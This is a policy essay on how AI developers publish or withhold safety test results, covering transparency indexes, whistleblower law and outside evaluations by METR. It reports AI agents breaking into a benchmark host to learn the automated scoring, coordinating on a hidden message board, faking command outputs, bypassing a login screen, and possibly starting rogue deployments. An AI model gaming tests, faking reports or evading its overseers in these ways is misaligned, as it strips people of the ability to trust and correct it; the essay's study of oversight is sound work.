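No regulator or other outsider has a list of the safety tests that AI developers run. Developers decide what to test, when and on which version of a model, and they can repeat a test many times during training. They can run an automated test overnight and then forget about it, unlike a clinical trial with 150 patients, which is a distinct event that takes months.

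Even with a list, researchers would have to agree on which results were unfavourable. The FDA judged each drug trial against a goal the company had set beforehand, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. A high score on a hacking test raises safety concerns but is also good advertising for the model, so a developer could have reasons both to publish it and to withhold it. A finding that a model deceives its testers raises safety concerns and is also bad advertising.

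*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that puts AI test results from many sources into one standard format. It covers only what its designers can work out from published results. The designers hope to link it to a system for registering tests in advance, once one exists.

Anthropic compared a draft system card with its internal chat messages, using a method similar to the drug researchers' on a small scale, but the comparison did not include a count of how many findings were made and how many were published.

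A register for AI could be fairly simple. Before running a major test on a model it might release, a developer would give an outside body the name of the test, the version of the model and the score that would cause concern. The developer would later report the result or explain why there wasn't one. The outside body could keep dangerous details secret but still publish the number of missing results. Routine checks during training would probably have to be exempt because there are so many of them.

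### Grades for what developers publish

Without a register, outsiders can audit only the documents that developers release. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers in six areas, two of which are relevant here. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside testing, and rewards for finding flaws. Information sharing covers how openly a company describes its models, reports serious incidents, and deals with governments.

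Independent reviewers read the evidence on each company and give a letter grade for each area, weighting the criteria as they see fit. The table compares the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions.

| Company | Risk assessment, 2025 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | B | B- |
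| Meta | D | D+ | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | C+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F | Not graded | D |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | D- |

Of the seven companies graded in both editions, four received higher grades for risk assessment and none received lower ones. Four received lower grades for information sharing. The largest drop was at xAI, which also, for the first time, did not return the institute's survey. These changes could give the impression that developers now test more and tell the public less.

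However, the grades are too rough for that. The panel of reviewers changed between the two editions, and the number of criteria for information sharing rose from six to ten. The new criteria include a company's position on AI legislation and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. Another criterion is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could therefore publish every safety test it had run and still lose marks for information sharing.

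The differences between companies are more informative than the trend. In 2025 the institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A year later, the same three companies led on both measures by a wide margin.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its standards may disadvantage Chinese companies, since voluntary self-regulation and public reporting are less common in China. In the 2026 edition, it gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to help with this. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it can't check them.

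### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses much narrower criteria. It gave 13 developers of large general-purpose models one point for each of 100 items of information they disclosed adequately. The items range from the sources of training data to water use, and only some concern safety tests. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time.

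The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. The scored models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well out of date, but this is the latest edition.

On the safety items, 12 of the 13 companies had published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. A company that published its risk tests after release would have failed this item, as would one that never published any. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

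The average had fallen from 58 in 2024, but the drop probably overstates how much more secretive developers became. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Four companies new to the index also scored badly, and without them the average would have been about 49.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell more clearly, from 74% to 30%, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers don't identify which company gave which reason, but one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept because the three highest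 scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers.

All the companies could dispute their scores, including those that the researchers scored without their help. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated the information on about 19 items, and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The average score would therefore have been about 31 if the researchers had published their first scores.

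An auditor who marks information as absent may just have failed to find it. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers also had an AI agent search for the same information. The agent found relevant public material that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 items per company, although it missed material for eight.

The index has also shown that companies hold publishable information that they don't release until asked. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, mostly about labour, computing power and the rules for users rather than safety tests. Much of the information on those subjects had evidently gone unpublished out of habit or lack of effort, since the companies were willing to release it for a better score.

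### Audits of system cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, the shorter documents from which system cards developed. Technical subjects appeared in more than 90% of them, while subjects critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. These figures may overstate how informative the cards are, because a subject can count as present without much detail.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, looked for child safety tests in the documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only OpenAI's two Sora models had cards with sections on child safety and abuse material. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no tests on sexual content or children. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card.

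As the paper warns, a company may have safeguards it doesn't document. But in Grok's case there is other evidence of a problem, since former employees have said that safety staff repeatedly warned managers about abusive images.

Promises to publish can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' safety policies and gave Amazon 21% for the transparency of its test results. Amazon had promised to publish "information about" its safety evaluations when it launched a frontier model. It could keep that promise by naming the tests and omitting any worrying scores.

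A long and complete card isn't necessarily a good one, either. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that their tests were sound, when it shows only that they filled in the form. A company can therefore do well in this kind of audit by describing weak tests thoroughly.

### Missing, unfavourable or deliberate

People who accuse a company of hiding results may mean that some results are missing, that unfavourable results are missing more often than favourable ones, or that the company left results out on purpose. Each claim needs different evidence.

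| Claim | Drug trials | AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Results are missing | Shown by direct counts | Shown, but nobody outside knows how many |
| Unfavourable results are missing more often | Shown for antidepressants | Plausible but untested |
| The omission is deliberate | Not settled by the counts | Not settled by the audits |

Some AI results are certainly missing from the public record. Anthropic's review of its own draft card found observations that the draft covered only in aggregate, and the US government never published the results of an exercise that found 139 ways around AI safeguards. The audits are weaker evidence of missing results, because a missing document doesn't prove that there was a test to report.

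Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published timely tests of their models' risks. This is the best evidence that AI developers hold back unfavourable results, but it is limited because any unpublished risk tests might have had reassuring results. Showing selective publication would require evidence that worrying risk test results were less likely to be published than reassuring ones.

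Developers also disclose some bad news, which is some evidence against a simple pattern of concealment. Anthropic published the finding that all its models then on sale tried to get past a login screen without a password, and OpenAI's safety chief said publicly that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed alignment tests. These disclosures don't show how much developers leave out, and outsiders can read the most bad news about the companies that publish the most.

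Intent is even harder to establish. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the drug companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. Journal rejection can't explain what a developer leaves out of its own system card, but the developer may not have meant to mislead. It may have run out of time, judged a finding trivial, needed a partner's permission or feared helping criminals. In the tobacco and PFAS cases, the evidence of intent came from internal documents, not from counting publications.

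Readers know that something is missing when a developer marks a passage as withheld from an outside evaluator's report, but most omissions from system cards are unmarked.

Researchers could test for selective publication on a small scale without waiting for a register. They could run a set of public safety tests on every major model and check whether developers tended to leave out the ones where their models did badly. Outsiders already do much of the testing after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 post-release sources of results on models' social impacts, and 211 of them contained only third-party results. But outsiders can't repeat tests on a version without safeguards or on a model that never launches, and some of the most serious findings come from those tests.

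## Employment contracts, trade secrets and whistleblower law

Employees can reveal test results that outsiders cannot obtain, but their contracts expose them to penalties for doing so. Whistleblower laws protect them from some of these penalties, but mostly when they report to managers or officials, who seldom publish what they learn.

### What employees sign

New staff at an AI company normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to pass on confidential information. It usually covers anything the company has not published, and it continues after they leave. If an employee breaks it, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. Often the company doesn't need to go to court, because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason and so can act on a suspicion they could not prove.

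Trade-secret law would bind the employee even without a contract. Under American federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's training methods easily meet this definition, but a bad test result may not. Rivals might learn from it which safeguards fail, but much of the damage to the company would be embarrassment, which doesn't make the information valuable to competitors. The same law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover telling a reporter or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

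A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Someone who has signed one can't safely say in an interview that the company's published tests look weak.

Companies often attach their strictest terms to something a departing employee needs, as Brown & Williamson did with Jeffrey Wigand's family health benefits. Shares give AI companies similar power over their staff, who receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages. Even after shares in a private company vest, staff can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale.

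### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused to sign, or exclude that person from share sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million in vested shares, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites a post on the discussion site LessWrong, according to which more than 500 former employees were already bound. The secrecy clause helps explain how the practice spread so far without attracting attention, since it forbade anyone who had signed from warning others.

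The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to cancel shares, and had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and carried Altman's signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had made the same promise in return.

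AIWI reports that only five former employees have publicly confirmed their release. The other 500 may also have been released, since most people have no reason to announce it. The release left the non-disclosure agreements in place, so former staff could now criticise OpenAI but still could not publish the test results that had led to their criticism.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to it, and has enforced this rule against both private and listed companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any right to a whistleblower award. OpenAI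 replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms.

The SEC's rule is of limited use to safety staff because it protects reports that a company has misled investors. An employee worried about a dangerous model would have to argue that the company had misled investors about the danger. Frances Haugen made a similar argument about Facebook.

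### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter from AI company staff followed on 4 June 2024. Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names, including Kokotajlo, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to pledge not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. The fourth pledge they sought was not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

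The last commitment would have permitted some leaks, but the signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first try a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. The proposal was close to the European Union's rules, which also allow public disclosure as a last resort.

AIWI says that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, but it also acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

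### What the laws cover

Whistleblower laws can override a contract. California's SB 53, for example, bars the largest AI developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain disclosures. The table compares the main laws for people who work at AI companies.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Employer, government | Yes |
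| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Employer, attorney general, federal authorities | 1 January 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Suspected violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Employer, public bodies | In this form since 26 January 2022 |
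| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, for its own rules | Employer, attorney general, state emergency agency, federal authorities | 1 January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | 2 August 2026 |

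The table omits federal law because there is no general federal rule. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation by default. Federal laws cover only particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer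 or user.

Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a model that will tell anyone claiming to be an inspector how to silence the alarms at a water plant. Suppose the tester who found this works in California, and Larkfield decides to launch the model anyway. The flaw could harm thousands of people, but it probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It doesn't involve any of the weapons the law lists, the model hasn't escaped anyone's control, and a person would silence the alarms, not the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* similarly notes that the law excludes cyberattacks that a human directs a model to carry out, however large.

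Now suppose the tester finds that Larkfield's agent, while working on an unrelated task, breaks into a copy of the plant's control system without anyone asking it to. If the tester reasonably believes that a real attack of this kind could injure more than 50 people, this result probably does qualify.

SB 53 also protects employees who report danger only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester almost certainly fits that description, but an engineer who reads a test result in a chat channel may not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

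SB 53 does not protect outside contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for flaws. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

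### Telling the employer

If the tester takes the break-in result to a manager, SB 53 forbids Larkfield from retaliating. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

A company might argue that a tester who reports a test result is just doing their job and so isn't a whistleblower. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that laws explicitly rule out this argument, as California's general whistleblower law does. SB 53's section on dangers does not, but the argument would make little sense there because the law specifically protects people whose job is to assess such risks.

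A tester can use the anonymous channel with only a good-faith belief that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" there is one. If the company identifies the sender of a sincere but poorly supported report, the sender may have no claim under SB 53.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

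Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can also ask a court for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and recover their legal fees if they win. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while a company that fails to publish a required document can owe up to $1 million. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the employee's own lawsuit is likely to be the only significant deterrent to retaliation.

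### Telling the government

The tester could instead send the break-in result to California's attorney general or a federal authority without telling Larkfield first. SB 53 protects disclosures to either. Its section on dangers does not list California's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though developers must report their incidents to that office.

Employees who can point to a violation of law have a wider choice, because California's general law protects any employee who reports one to any government agency. SB 53 made this protection much more useful for safety findings by creating new rules that a company can break. One forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If Larkfield's system card said that its agents had never attacked anything unprompted, even an engineer outside the safety team could report the break-in result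 as evidence that the card was false. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a card that merely omitted the result would be a harder case.

The government may not do much with the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The public is unlikely to see the report, since it is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of such reports, but only in anonymous, aggregated form.

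A tester in New York would have had similar protection under the RAISE Act as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025. That version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. The amended version she signed in March 2026 removed these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports and penalties, but none on whistleblowers.

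This matters less than it seems, because New York's general whistleblower law is unusually broad. Before 2022 it covered only current employees who disclosed an actual violation that also endangered the public, as JD Supra's *Employers Beware* explains. It now covers former employees and many independent contractors, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021), and a reasonable belief that there was a violation is enough. A danger can count even if it is legal and threatens only one person. A New York tester could therefore probably report Larkfield's first flaw, about silencing alarms, although a colleague in California could not rely on SB 53 to do so. Workers in New York must try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

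Illinois copied California's definitions in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the whistleblower rules apply from January 2027 and the audit rules a year later. The Illinois law also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. It does not repeat California's rules on the burden of proof or legal fees, so employees may have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025, that act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. SB 315 amends the Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations of the new AI law as well, according to BillTrack50.

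Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an employee can report directly to the authorities, including the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The directive protects only reports of legal breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that found a serious danger and did nothing might be in breach. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, and it is unclear how much it would help a tester in San Francisco.

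### Telling an outside safety group

No American law in the table would protect a tester who distrusts the government's expertise and emails the break-in result to researchers at an independent safety organisation. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote, after OpenAI's three dismissals, that such disclosures are "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be.

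There are good reasons for the second part, although Bullock doesn't explain it in the quoted comments. A private group has no particular duty to the public, may lack the security to protect what it receives, and could pass it on. Some safety results would help an attacker. A law that protected disclosure to any organisation calling itself a safety group might also protect disclosure to a competitor's allies or a front for a foreign government.

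Whistleblower groups want broader legal protections. AIWI's guide recommends protecting evaluators who assist official investigations and third parties that assess risks for a developer. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California's protections look inadequate as written, but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. These proposals mostly concern who may disclose information, and do less to answer Bullock's objection about who may receive it. The Right to Warn letter challenged his view more directly by asking that staff be able to raise concerns with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.

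The best argument for such a channel is that reports made through the protected ones may not result in any action. An attorney general's office with no AI specialists may not recognise a serious result, but an experienced evaluator might within hours. Bullock's own institute says that California's agencies need access to specialised expertise. A compromise would be to protect confidential reports to a short list of government-approved organisations that must keep dangerous details secret. This would meet most of the objections, but the organisations would depend on the government's approval, which could be a problem if a finding embarrassed the government.

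### Telling the press

A tester who gives the result to a newspaper has no protection under SB 53, SB 315 or the general laws of California and New York, even if the finding is correct and the danger is enormous. Larkfield could dismiss the tester and sue for breach of contract, and perhaps for disclosing a trade secret.

American law protects government employees better than company employees. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act lets most federal employees tell anyone, including a reporter, about a substantial and specific danger, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some long flights. An official who leaked the government's unpublished report on 139 ways around AI safeguards might therefore have had better protection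 than a company tester who leaked an equally worrying result.

The EU directive protects some disclosures to the public. Workers can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and received no appropriate response, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, that the authorities would probably fail to act, or that reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions does not break trade-secret law.

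Under these rules, an email to a private organisation such as a safety group is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. A European tester who privately consulted an evaluator might therefore have less protection than one who gave the same result to a newspaper.

### The bill before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. None of these had become law when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch reviewed them on 20 August 2026.

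Grassley's federal bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have given that employee any protection. SB 53 would have helped only if the employee could reasonably have expected more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or had known of a violation. The employee would have had a much better case under Grassley's bill.

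The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Employees could take a complaint to federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided it within 180 days, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. The bill covers reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, so it would add no protection for someone who told a newspaper or a safety group.

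Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could still leave out outside evaluators under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap could matter a lot because nearly all the rules an American developer might break are state rules. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without passing federal whistleblower protections, employees could have fewer rights than they do now.

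### What developers must report themselves

The law already requires companies to disclose some findings, so their release doesn't depend on a whistleblower. Under SB 53, a large developer that launches a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Companies seldom publish how many operations they used, so outsiders can't always tell whether the law applies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

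A summary can leave out a lot, and companies may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A company does not have to publish a summary for a model it never launches. It must still send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months, but the office keeps these summaries confidential.

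Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
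- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most bad test results would not count as reportable incidents. Only the last category can apply before anybody is hurt, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If Larkfield designed a test to see whether its model would disable monitoring, and the model did so every time, the company would not have to report an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't clearly qualify either, because nobody was injured and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires.

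New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in January 2027, but they use the same four categories. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, so it could reveal that the company skipped tests it had promised to run, but not necessarily the results of the tests it did run.

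### The 2026 subpoenas

Investigators can demand much more information than the reporting laws require. In autumn 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks related to the company's models, according to Nolan.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

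A non-disclosure agreement does not excuse anyone from answering a valid subpoena, so the FTC could obtain test results that employees may not publish. But under federal law, the agency does not have to release documents it obtains this way in response to freedom-of-information requests.

The FTC's investigation may still make it easier for employees to report findings. The agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which is not limited to listed disasters or to harms above a threshold of 50 casualties. If Larkfield advertised its model as safe for use in water plants after the tester had found the flaw with the alarms, the tester could report a suspected violation of consumer law. California's general whistleblower law would protect that report, even though the flaw itself is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

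## Agreements between developers and outside evaluators

American law doesn't protect an employee who sends a worrying test result to an outside safety group, but a developer can choose to give the same group access to its internal results. The group accepts limits on what it can repeat, and publishes a report after the developer has checked the text for secrets. The report is an authorised disclosure, but because the developer doesn't write it, it may contain conclusions that the developer would have preferred to leave out.

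### Who sets the terms

For now, developers usually decide whether to give outside evaluators access, what to show them and for how long. Illinois will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has worked with most of the leading American developers. It runs on donations and doesn't take payment for its assessments, but companies give it free access to their models.

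METR also limits what its own staff know. In a February post on protecting confidential information, METR (2026) described six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes a leak through METR less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to question the team's judgement.

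The terms vary widely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the rules for its work at OpenAI, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the rules for a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. While that study was under way, Anthropic announced a new arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

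| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic, new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Three people for six days | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people, ongoing |
| What the company could remove | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Any non-public information | Only information in narrow categories set in advance |
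| What METR could say about removals | Whether important information was missing that it couldn't describe | Whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it | What it thought of the removals, including whether they were justified |

A right to remove any non-public information is nearly a veto over the evidence, because nearly everything METR went to see was non-public.

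The new arrangement gives METR's staff Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can require METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.

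Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. This makes many such conversations part of the job, which could matter a lot to staff who saw OpenAI dismiss Tomek Korbak, METR's contact there.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Much of METR's work is checking a developer's own argument that its models are safe enough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and also judged the redactions against four criteria.

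METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. It saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had affected its conclusions, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

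In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in one part of a report. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on their differences. If it had released only the updated review, few people would have known how weak the original argument was.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also from May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies themselves used the models. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

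In that summary, METR said it had relied on information that readers couldn't see, but it described the companies as a group. Grouping them may make each company more willing to take part, since no single one gets the blame. But someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether all four companies had the problem to the same degree.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was originally going to last two days. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample could easily have missed agents that behaved differently.

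METR pointed out gaps in the data in its first two drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back after each. The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It checked a sample of messages and concluded that this material covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. Listing the gaps in a draft is probably one of the few ways an evaluator can press for more access, because the company knows readers will see the same list if the gaps remain.

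About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of some of their own commands. The fakes the team found were small trials, but the team warned that it could have missed more convincing ones. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered any of this from its own logs.

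OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had been told to do, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the company's planned fixes would be enough, and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The agents' use of the German wiki became known nine days after METR published, though METR had mentioned in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers said the models had been improvising message boards since May.

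METR's public report showed where OpenAI had made most of its cuts, in more detail than system cards usually give. METR's private report to OpenAI had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. It noted in footnotes that OpenAI had also removed some numbers and part of one agent's name. At the top of the report, METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the cuts it had noted.

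The team still depended on OpenAI for almost everything. It couldn't collect data directly from the company's systems or run the unreleased model that had led the attack. The three members had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Much of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident, and about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

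### What Anthropic withheld in October and November

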